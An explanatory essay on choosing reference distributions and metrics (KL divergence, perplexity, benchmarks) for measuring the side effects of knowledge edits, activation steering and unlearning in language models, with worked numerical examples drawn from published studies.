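# Choosing reference distributions for measuring the side effects of model edits

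## Edits, side effects and what a measurement needs

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the program on a very large amount of text. Because training is slow and expensive, developers who want to change one thing about a finished model usually try to edit the model directly, for example to correct an outdated fact or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

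An edit is a change to a trained model that the developer intends to be narrow. The target is the behaviour or knowledge the developer wants to change. A side effect, which some papers call a collateral or off-target effect, is any change in behaviour outside the target. Side effects are hard to rule out because in most neural networks every prediction depends on all the weights. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) gave this as the reason that repairing one answer can spoil others.

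Nobody can check a model's response to every possible text, so a test for side effects uses a sample. The reference distribution is the collection of inputs from which the sample is drawn, together with the weight each kind of input gets. Two teams that test the same edit on different reference distributions can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Three kinds of edit

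Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer to a chosen factual question. For example, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, to name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of Motion, a video-effects program. The new answer is deliberately false. Researchers like to test with falsehoods because a model that starts crediting Microsoft with Motion after an edit almost certainly got that from the edit, whereas it might have learned a true fact in training.

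Activation steering leaves the weights alone. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and steering adds a fixed direction to them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

where h is the activation, v the direction, α the strength, and n̄ a scaling factor that adjusts for differences between layers. Say a developer wants shorter answers. One set of prompts brings out concise replies and another suppresses them; the difference between the average activations on the two sets is the direction. The developer adds it at every token while the model runs, and the effect ends when the adding stops.

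Unlearning changes a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. A developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of virology, for example, because some of it could help a person make a biological weapon. The developer usually works from a forget set, the examples whose influence the edit should remove, and a retain set, the rest of the training data. Unlike knowledge editing, which replaces an old answer with a new one, unlearning only removes knowledge.

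### Where the target ends

Some inputs are clearly inside or outside the scope of an edit. The Motion edit targets the prompt "Motion is a product of" and any rephrasing of it, and a soup recipe is unrelated to the edit. It is less clear whether the edited model should also say that Motion runs on Windows, or send a user with a broken copy to Microsoft's help desk. If it does, one tester will record a side effect and another will record an edit that has generalized properly.

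*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. In the paper's example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister. Its scope includes the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and the true-or-false claim that Theresa May holds the office, though neither repeats the wording of the edit. The paper concedes that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so whoever builds the dataset defines the boundary by supplying one rule for drawing inputs inside the scope and another for drawing inputs outside it.

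More careful labelling may not find a true boundary between an edit's correct consequences and its side effects, because there may not always be one. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing has inherited the problem of belief revision, which philosophers have worked on for decades without settling. If an edit tells a model that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't determine where the prime minister lives now. If an edit tells it that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, Canadian or something else. Whether a test marks "Obama is Canadian" as damage or as correct, it has picked one of several possible worlds.

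In unlearning, the same result can be a failure or a success, depending on what the edit was meant to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers call unlearning. A developer who deletes a user's data wants to undo the influence of those particular examples, while one who removes a dangerous capability wants the whole concept gone, including the many instances that the forget set does not list. If the model now fails on an unlisted instance, the first developer would count that as a side effect and the second as the intended result. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing knowledge of virology may worsen a model's answers about allergies. Most people would call that damage, but someone who wanted to remove everything about how the immune system responds to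 a pathogen might not.

Even in steering, where the developer names the behaviour to change, what counts as a side effect depends on how finely the list of behaviours is divided. Ong and colleagues call the effect on the steered behaviour the self-effect and the effects on all others cross-effects, which they count as side effects. Their list of 67 behaviours includes both conciseness and depth of explanation, so shallower explanations count as a side effect of steering towards concise answers. If the list merged the two, the same change would count as part of the target effect.

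### A general side-effect score

Once someone has drawn the boundary, most measurements have the same form. Write f for the model before the edit, f′ for the model after it, and D for the reference distribution. The side-effect score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,d\big(f(x),\, f'(x)\big)\,\big]$$

The formula averages d, a measure of how much the two models' behavior differs, over inputs x drawn from D. Sinitsin and colleagues gave two versions of this in 2020. In one, d is 1 if the edit changes the model's prediction and 0 if it does not, and the average runs over a "control" set of inputs. In the other, d is the KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. The formula compares f′ with the earlier model, but a tester can also compare f′ with the correct answers or with a model retrained from scratch.

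The formula leaves open the inputs, the comparison d, and the way of summarising many differences in one number.

Ong and colleagues point out that a side effect is observable only where the affected behaviour has an opportunity to appear. If steering makes a model less willing to refuse harmful requests, an encyclopedia article will hardly reveal it, because it contains no requests. They therefore use six sets of 16 prompts each, ranging from coding problems and upset customers to borderline-harmful requests. Pooling the sets gives borderline requests one sixth of the weight. That is presumably far more than their share of ordinary use, but the extra weight is sensible for someone worried about refusals.

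An editing method can also have a reference distribution built into it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a knowledge-editing method that rewrites one weight matrix in one layer. ROME chooses the rewrite that least disturbs the layer's other stored associations, which it estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The differences are usually summarised by their mean, which can stay small even when a few contexts change completely. A quantile is stricter. The 99th percentile, for example, is the level that 99 per cent of the sampled differences stay below. The maximum is the strictest summary. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, use it in their definition of editing, which requires the difference to stay under a fixed limit for every input that the edit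 should leave alone. This standard is attractive, but no finite test can establish that an edit meets it, because the largest difference in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that large. High quantiles have a milder form of the same problem, since a sample of 100 inputs contains almost no information about what happens once in a thousand.

### Next-token distributions, KL divergence and perplexity

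Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. Many side-effect scores use this distribution as f(x), the output that d compares.

Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take the input "Final Cut Pro is a product of". It concerns a different Apple program, so the Motion edit should leave the answer alone. Suppose the edit shifts the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

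| Next token | Before, P | After, P′ | P × ln(P / P′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.376 |
| Microsoft | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| Google | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.237 |

The sum in the last column is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the edit has moved this prediction by 0.237 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if the edit cuts a token's probability to zero from a nonzero value. The order of the distributions also matters, and swapping P and P′ in the same table gives 0.320. Side-effect tests commonly put the earlier model first, so its probabilities weight the sum. The score then rises sharply when the edit takes probability away from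 tokens that had high probability under the earlier model.

Other comparisons give different results on the same row of numbers. "Apple" is still the most likely token, so a test that looks only at the top answer records no change. Total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved, is 0.3. Some tests look at only two tokens, the old answer and the new one. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then also raised the model's scores for related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" cannot detect.

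Even a full next-token distribution covers only one step. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that two models can agree on the first token of a reply and then differ in how they hedge or justify the rest, so they compare whole written answers. Computing an exact KL divergence over whole answers is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible continuation. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) uses a shortcut for running text. It takes a passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, computes the next-token divergence at each position given the preceding words, and averages over the positions. Each position acts as a separate input, so a long passage supplies hundreds.

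Perplexity takes less compute to measure, and it describes one model at a time. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on a text. A model that assigned probability 1/4 to every token in a text would have a perplexity of 4 on that text. Lower perplexity is better. If the text in the example continues with "Apple", the perplexity on that token rises from 1/0.8 = 1.25 before the edit to 1/0.5 = 2 after it.

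This calculation uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the edit had left "Apple" at 0.8 and moved the other two tokens from 0.1 each to 0.19 and 0.01, the perplexity on "Apple" would have stayed at 1.25, while the KL divergence would have been 0.166 nats. The change in loss can also be positive or negative, so an edited model that predicts some tokens worse and others better may have the same perplexity as before. KL divergences cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative.

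### Three families of reference distribution

Most published tests draw their inputs from one of three sources. One is generic text, such as passages from Wikipedia, books or the web, which is meant to represent language in general. Testers compute KL divergence or perplexity on these passages.

Neighbouring prompts are close to the target in subject, wording or form, but their answers should stay the same after the edit. For an edit to one person's mother tongue, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the neighbouring prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". An edit's specificity, or locality, is how well it leaves such non-target behaviour unchanged.

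Benchmark suites are fixed sets of scored tasks that check general ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is a common one. With these suites, people decide in advance which abilities matter, and Pope and colleagues consider the suites poorly suited to finding unexpected changes.

A single evaluation can draw on several of these. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from reciting particular passages of text. They checked other contexts that call for the same words as the suppressed passage, the KL divergence on random contexts, and the likelihood of Wikipedia text along with scores on several benchmarks. Running all these checks takes more work, but the Motion edit suggests why it can be worthwhile.

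Yang and colleagues tested that edit's locality with sampled questions that the edit should not affect. Like neighbouring prompts, these are short completions with a known answer. The edit scored 1, the best possible result, even though the edited GPT-2-XL had more or less stopped working. Its perplexity on ordinary English sentences was 6,275, against 68 for the original model. Its accuracy on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50 per cent, fell from 71 to 55 per cent. Another of their edits, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 on locality but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged.

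## KL divergence and perplexity on generic text

Perplexity on ordinary English sentences revealed the damage from the Motion edit, which had a perfect score on the locality test. Generic text is easy to use because it needs no labels or grading, and an edit that badly damages the whole model will raise perplexity on almost any of it. Smaller changes are harder to measure because the result depends on choices that papers tend to leave to an appendix, such as which token the tester reads and which model comes first in the KL divergence formula.

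### The procedure

The tester first picks a corpus. The traditional choice is Wikipedia text, often the WikiText collection. For the Motion test, Yang and colleagues built a set of 10,000 English sentences of uniform length from Wikipedia, books and web pages, with subsets of 1,000 and 50 for quick checks. A tester evaluating a chatbot may prefer logged conversations, such as WildChat, which has about a million exchanges between people and chatbots.

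Next, the tester runs both models on each text. Both receive the same preceding tokens at every position, so any difference there comes from the edit. The tester then averages the KL divergence over positions and texts:

$$\bar K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,P'(\cdot\mid x_{i,<t})\big)$$

Here N is the number of texts, T_i is the number of positions in text i, and P and P′ are the models before and after the edit. This version gives every text equal weight, whereas pooling the positions would give longer texts more weight.

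Different releases of a corpus can have different contents under the same name. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took the first English user message from each conversation in a July 2024 copy of WildChat, which gave them 602,365 prompts. About a fifth came from conversations marked as toxic in the dataset or flagged by a moderation filter. The current standard release omits the toxic conversations. Two testers who report KL divergence "on WildChat" may therefore have used quite different mixtures, and the one using the current release is less likely to notice a change in how the model handles abusive users.

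### Chat templates and token positions

Chat software wraps each user message in a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The template affects which token the model produces next, so the result of a test that examines only one token can depend entirely on the template.

Schwarzer and Niekum faced this problem when they fine-tuned small Qwen3 models in a game where the model must not reveal a password. One training method made the model's worst failures easier to forecast, and the other minimized the probability of a leak. Fine-tuning can change a model more broadly than an edit should, but here too ordinary behaviour was supposed to stay the same. To check this, they measured KL divergence at the first generated token on 256 WildChat prompts.

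Under Qwen3's default template, that token opens a thinking block, the reasoning that comes before the reply, with probability 0.999. It is almost the same token whatever the user has asked. The password scores, by contrast, came from the first token of a reply with thinking turned off. The two positions gave very different divergences, in nats:

| Training method | First generated token, default template | First token of reply, thinking off |
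|---|---|---|
| Forecastability training | 0.0064 | 1.35 |
| Direct risk minimization | 0.95 | 2.44 |

Forecastability training appears to have changed the model about 150 times less than direct minimization did when measured at the opening of the thinking block, but only 1.8 times less at the start of the reply. Both measurements are valid. The larger ratio is a fair guide to use with thinking on, where the forecastability-trained models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally and the others answered 0 to 9.

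In another set of runs, low divergence at the first generated token did not mean that the model's replies were intact. The training aimed to stop replies from beginning with offensive words, and a KL penalty at the first generated token was meant to preserve all other behavior. At that token, the divergence of the selected models never exceeded 0.53 nats, and for the 4-billion-parameter models trained by direct minimization it was about 0.002. At the first token of a reply with thinking off, the same models had average divergences of 6.8 to 14.8 nats, depending on size, and they began every reply with a pair of asterisks. The models that Schwarzer and Niekum sampled from gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and the paper does not count these runs as evidence for its method. Later runs applied the penalty at the reply's first token and also made other changes to the training.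 Those models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

Even the way a program truncates long prompts can change the result. Cutting prompts to 512 tokens from the right removed the end of the template from 30 of the 256 prompts and changed the 1.35 in the table to 1.02.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) plots the KL divergence at each token of replies from Gemma-7B-it, a small Google chat model, when it is steered towards compliance and when it is steered towards JSON output. In both cases, the divergence peaks in the first few tokens and then settles. Those tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, so averaging over a long reply can make a decisive change look minor.

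A chat log also contains positions inside the user's message. The divergence there measures a change in how the model predicts the user's text, which matters little to anyone who only reads its replies. *KLOD* (2026), a knowledge-editing paper, computes separate averages for positions that predict prompt tokens and positions that predict answer tokens. The position of the last prompt token belongs with the answer, because the model predicts the answer's first token there. For prompts about the edited fact, the paper also compares the relative probabilities of all tokens other than the target, which separates the intended change from unintended drift in the other probabilities.

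### Fixed text and the model's own output

The procedure above uses teacher forcing, which means that both models predict each token from the preceding tokens of an existing text rather than from their own output. If the edited model would have generated a wrong token, that token therefore never enters the context for its later predictions.

The alternative is to let a model write replies and compare the two models along them. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the chain rule to split the divergence between whole replies into steps:

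$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The original model is π, the steered model is π_u, x is the prompt, and y_<t is the part of the reply already written. The expectation is over partial replies generated by the steered model, so a tester can estimate the sum from a sample of its replies. Swapping the two models in the formula gives the divergence in the other direction, which requires text generated by the original model. An average over Wikipedia passages doesn't estimate the divergence in either direction, because neither model generated the passages.

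Suppose steering makes a model occasionally open a reply with a joke and then keep joking where the original model would turn serious. A tester who compares the two models on the original model's replies, which almost never contain jokes, would detect little more than the slightly higher chance of an opening joke. Testing on the steered model's own replies would also measure the continued joking.

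Fixed text is still practical because it requires no generation and every edit is tested on the same inputs. When each edited model generates its own text, the scores of two edits differ partly because the texts differ.

### The direction of the divergence

Side-effect tests usually compute KL(before‖after). Consider a continuation that the model should never produce, such as the first token of instructions for making a poison. Suppose its probability was 0.000001 before the edit and is 0.01 after it, while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The two directions then give

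$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}\,\|\,\text{after})=10^{-6}\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01}+0.999999\,\ln\frac{0.999999}{0.99}\approx 0.010$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})=0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082$$

The edit makes the continuation ten thousand times more likely, raising its probability from one in a million to 1%, but the usual direction, KL(before‖after), is only 0.010 nats. This direction weights each term by its probability before the edit, so the continuation's own term has a weight of one in a million. Nearly all of the 0.010 comes from the other tokens, which lost a little probability. If the continuation had started at one in a trillion and risen to the same 1%, KL(before‖after) would still be 0.010, while KL(after‖before) would be 0.22.

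When an edit lowers a continuation's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001, KL(before‖after) is larger than KL(after‖before). The usual direction, KL(before‖after), is therefore reasonable for someone worried about lost abilities, but it understates new behaviour. On fixed text, the same two runs give both values, so there is little reason to report only one.

A symmetric measure does not solve the problem. Rizwan and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. For the poison example, the divergence is only 0.0035 nats. They also restrict the comparison to tokens in either model's top 20, 50 or 100, so a continuation outside both lists is not counted.

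Papers differ in the order of the two models in the KL divergence, so anyone comparing figures across papers needs to check which order each one uses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put the earlier model first and measure the divergence at the last token of a query. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses the same order for its main off-target measure and the reverse for one of its diagnostics.

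### How large is large?

A divergence of 0.1 means little without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many pairs of models on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of training text. The last five rows are medians:

| Pair of models | Divergence, bits per byte |
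|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Same small model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any types | 2.2 |

Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. On this scale, an edit to a single fact that moved a model by 0.1 bits per byte would have changed it about as much as retraining it from a different random start, and few people would call such an edit narrow.

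To convert the scale to nats per token, multiply by 0.693 and by the number of bytes in a token, which is around four in English, so 0.1 bits per byte becomes 0.28 nats per token. The converted figures should not serve as thresholds for the average in the procedure above, because Kishino and colleagues used whole texts instead of averaging next-token divergences. They took the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give each text, and estimated the divergence from how much that difference varies across the texts. An edit that lowered the log-probability of every text by the same amount would therefore score zero.

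The choice of text matters here too. Different random samples from the Pile gave very similar estimates, but Kishino and colleagues did not test text from another domain. A tester can get a more trustworthy baseline by measuring a familiar change, such as quantization of the same model, on the same corpus and at the same positions as the edit. If the edit changes the model more than a compression that its users already accept, it deserves a closer look.

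### Perplexity as an alarm for collapse

Generic text is most useful for detecting edits that have broken the model. Running a full round of benchmarks after every edit takes far too long, so in 2024 Yang and colleagues looked for a quicker check. They first tested whether perplexity tracks ability. For each of three models, GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, they used various editing methods to produce 23 damaged versions, with perplexities from near the original level up to about 50,000. They then ran these versions on benchmarks of reasoning, reading and factual recall, and found that higher perplexity was associated with lower scores on every task.

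They then applied four editing methods to the three models, one edit at a time, with facts from two standard datasets. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 on the 50-sentence set as a collapse. Single ROME edits from the CounterFact dataset collapsed GPT-2-XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21. CounterFact has 21,919 records, so even GPT-J collapsed in only about 0.4 per cent of edits, and an average over edits would easily hide these cases. The worst edited GPT-J had a perplexity of 184,391, against 50 for the original, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 per cent to zero.

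*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced most of these collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code. ROME represents the subject of a fact by a vector called a key. The code computed this key in one place by averaging over several random opening phrases and in another place with no opening phrase. The two keys are usually similar, but when the subject is the first token of the prompt, they can differ so much that a denominator in the update formula is nearly zero and the change to the weights becomes very large. Using the averaged key throughout cut the highest perplexity among the GPT-2-XL collapse cases from 26,085 to 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also studied these single "disabling edits" and released a new code base.

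The collapse rate in the original study therefore mainly reflects one implementation, though measuring perplexity was still useful because it led to the discovery of the bug. The repaired code also demonstrates that low perplexity does not show whether an edit made the intended change. At first, the code made that change in only 5 per cent of the cases where GPT-2-XL had previously collapsed, because the test prompts still lacked an opening phrase. Adding one raised this to 100 per cent.

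The threshold of 1,000 is also far too high to detect milder damage. The Butterfly Effect study applied 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama2-7b with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, still far below the threshold, while the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent. This result suggests that Yang and colleagues were right to recommend perplexity only for monitoring drastic changes.

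### Wikipedia text inside the editing method

Like ROME, MEMIT uses generic text to limit what an edit disturbs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced it to insert thousands of facts at once. The method treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads a subject, such as "Michael Jordan", and the output Wk carries what the matrix has stored about it. MEMIT looks for a change Δ that solves

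$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{u}\big\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\big\|\Delta k\big\|^2$$

The sum runs over the u new facts, and m_i is the output that would make the model state fact i. The other term is the preservation term. It penalizes any change in the matrix's output on old keys. Nobody knows which keys the model learned in training, so MEMIT estimates the average from the hidden states that enter the matrix while the model reads a sample of text. The solution is

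$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\big(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1},\qquad C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[kk^{\top}\big]$$

where K₁ holds the new keys and R is the error of the old weights on the new facts. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers and repeats this calculation in each. The weight λ sets how much the old keys count, and it is a matter of tuning. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT with 100,000 Wikitext samples for both its models, but with λ at 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

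The formula gives rather little protection against side effects. The sample text affects it only through C₀, which measures how strongly that text activates each direction among the keys. An edit is therefore penalized heavily for disturbing directions that Wikipedia text uses heavily, but almost not at all for disturbing those it seldom uses. The term also applies to the output of single matrices and does not directly limit changes in the model's final predictions.

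Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, an open model whose training data is public, and varied only the text used to estimate C₀. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of the model's own pretraining mixture raised the score after editing from 0.14 to 0.24 on a coding test and from 0.35 to 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, barely changed, and the edits became slightly less effective.

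Their own method uses text that the model generates from a single random token. Without that token, the model tends to start with chat phrases such as "Certainly!", which makes the sample too narrow. They also tried this text with AlphaEdit, a related method that replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems when C₀ was computed from the model's own text and 10.9 per cent when it was computed from Wikipedia.

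Wikipedia is a poor place to look for side effects of methods that already minimize the edit's disturbance on that kind of text. A low KL divergence there partly shows that the optimization worked. A corpus that wasn't used in the edit and includes some code and mathematics would be a harder test.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues for dropping C₀. It finds that keys for different subjects are nearly orthogonal, so an update for one subject should barely affect another even without C₀. The inverse of C₀ also magnifies small differences in wording, which makes the edit fail on rephrased questions. But the orthogonality argument concerns facts about other subjects. Kwon and colleagues found the largest losses in mathematics and code, and the argument doesn't show that those abilities would survive without a preservation term.

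### KL penalties in steering

In steering, the divergence itself can serve as a training penalty. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, started from a practical problem: a steering vector strong enough to make a model more cautious also makes its ordinary answers worse. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model in advance so that it tolerates steering. At most training steps it draws a random steering vector v, applies it at random strength while the model reads a harmless question x, and penalizes

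$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{LLM}_v(x)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where LLM_v is the steered model in training and LLM is the original. At the remaining steps it applies no vector, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody steers it. The changed model comes first, so the penalty is hard on new behaviour.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, even though this training teaches the model to ignore the vectors. They attribute this to the training questions, which came from a general question-answering dataset that contains nothing like a jailbreak. The method thus depends on a reference distribution that leaves out jailbreaks. For the same reason, it would not penalize an unwanted change on unusual prompts.

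The gains from the extra training were modest. Stickland and colleagues measured the quality of Llama-2-7b-chat's answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, and tested an attack that writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Without steering, the model scored 6.53 and the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Strong steering cut the attack's success rate to 74 per cent with or without the extra training, while the quality score fell to 4.67 without it and 5.17 with it. With milder steering, the trained model scored 6.43, but the attack still succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

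Later work builds the divergence into the choice of the vector or its strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a bound on the divergence and scales the vector to stay within it. Entesari and colleagues optimize a separate vector for each position in a reply, with a reward for better answers and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The exact divergence between whole replies is awkward to optimize because steering one token changes the text that follows, so they use an approximation for small vectors:

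$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\,\|\,\pi)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{w\sim\pi}\big[(Wu)_w\big]$$

Here u is the vector at one position, W is the model's output matrix, and (Wu)_w is the amount that steering adds to the logit (raw score) of token w. Two vectors of the same length can affect the output very differently, which this penalty accounts for, unlike a penalty on length. The method reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

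The variance, however, weights each token by its probability under the original model. In the poison example, raising the continuation's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 requires adding about 9.2 to its logit. The approximation then gives 0.00004 nats, while the true value of KL(after‖before) is 0.082, about two thousand times larger. Entesari and colleagues state that the approximation holds only for small interventions, and making a rare token plausible requires a large one. The approximation therefore loses the advantage KL(after‖before) has in catching new behaviour.

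*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) penalizes only the terms of KL(before‖after) for tokens typical of refusals, because a penalty on every token would also penalize the change that steering is meant to produce. This partial sum is negative when steering makes refusal tokens more likely, so the paper adds a separate penalty for refusing harmless requests.

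## How an average hides damage in rare contexts

Once a tester has chosen the texts, token positions and direction for the KL divergence, they have thousands of separate divergences to summarize. Most testers average them. The average is a sensible summary of the total change across ordinary use, but a poor measure of change in a particular unusual kind of conversation, because rare conversations carry little weight in it.

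### Dilution across inputs

Suppose an edit barely affects most inputs but badly changes the model in one rare context. Let e be the context's share of the reference distribution, K the average divergence inside it, and k the average divergence everywhere else. The overall mean is

$$\bar K=(1-e)\,k+e\,K$$

Suppose an edit changes predictions by 0.01 nats in most contexts and by 5 nats in a rare context that accounts for 1 in 10,000 predictions. Five nats is a drastic change, because a token the model was certain of before the edit would have to fall to a probability of 0.7 per cent to produce it. Yet the damage in the rare context raises the mean only from 0.0100 to 0.0105 nats. An edit that changed every prediction by 0.0105 nats, with no extra damage in the rare context, would get the same score.

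A share of one in 10,000 is realistic for a context that matters. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. It also estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the users active in a given week show possible signs, so a tester who samples users will meet the context more often than one who samples messages. A sample of opening messages, like the one Schwarzer and Niekum took from WildChat, might contain even fewer cases than a random sample of messages if the signs tend to appear later in a conversation.

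Sampling makes things worse. A random sample of 2,000 messages misses a one-in-10,000 context entirely with probability

$$(1-0.0001)^{2000}\approx 0.82$$

In that case the tester's estimate is about 0.0100. With probability 0.16 the sample contains exactly one message from the context, and the estimate rises to about 0.0125. Over many samples the estimates average to the true mean of 0.0105, but hardly any single sample gives that value. A tester who gets the one strange message may well take it for a glitch and remove it.

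The table shows how many random prompts a tester needs for contexts of different rarity.

| Share of inputs | For a 95% chance of at least one | To collect about 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000,000 |

Now suppose the tester draws 300 prompts from the rare context itself. If the edited model failed on 1 per cent of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing none therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A random sample needs a hundred times as many prompts for a good chance of including one from the rare context, and one such prompt gives very little information about the failure rate.

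Those 300 prompts are hard to get. The calculation assumes that they are a random sample of the context, and prompts that a researcher makes up are not. Real messages are better, but someone has to find them. If one message in 10,000 is relevant, a classifier that catches every relevant message and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others would still flag about 100 irrelevant messages for each relevant one. People would have to read about 30,000 flagged messages to get 300 relevant ones.

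### Dilution across tokens

A second average, over the tokens of a reply, can hide just as much. Take a harmful request, and suppose that the first token of the reply opened a refusal with probability 0.99 before the edit and 0.05 after it. Counting only two outcomes, refusal or no refusal, the divergence at that token is

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05}+0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95}\approx 2.9$$

The KL divergence between the full next-token distributions is at least this large, because merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. If the reply is 200 tokens long and the other positions hardly change, the average is 0.015 nats per token.

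The other positions may well change very little if the tester measures along the original model's reply, because both models will probably keep refusing once that reply contains "I'm sorry, but I can't".

The two kinds of dilution multiply. If the edit destroys refusals only in a context that makes up one in 10,000 prompts, and all replies have about the same length, the damage adds 0.0000015 nats to the overall average per token.

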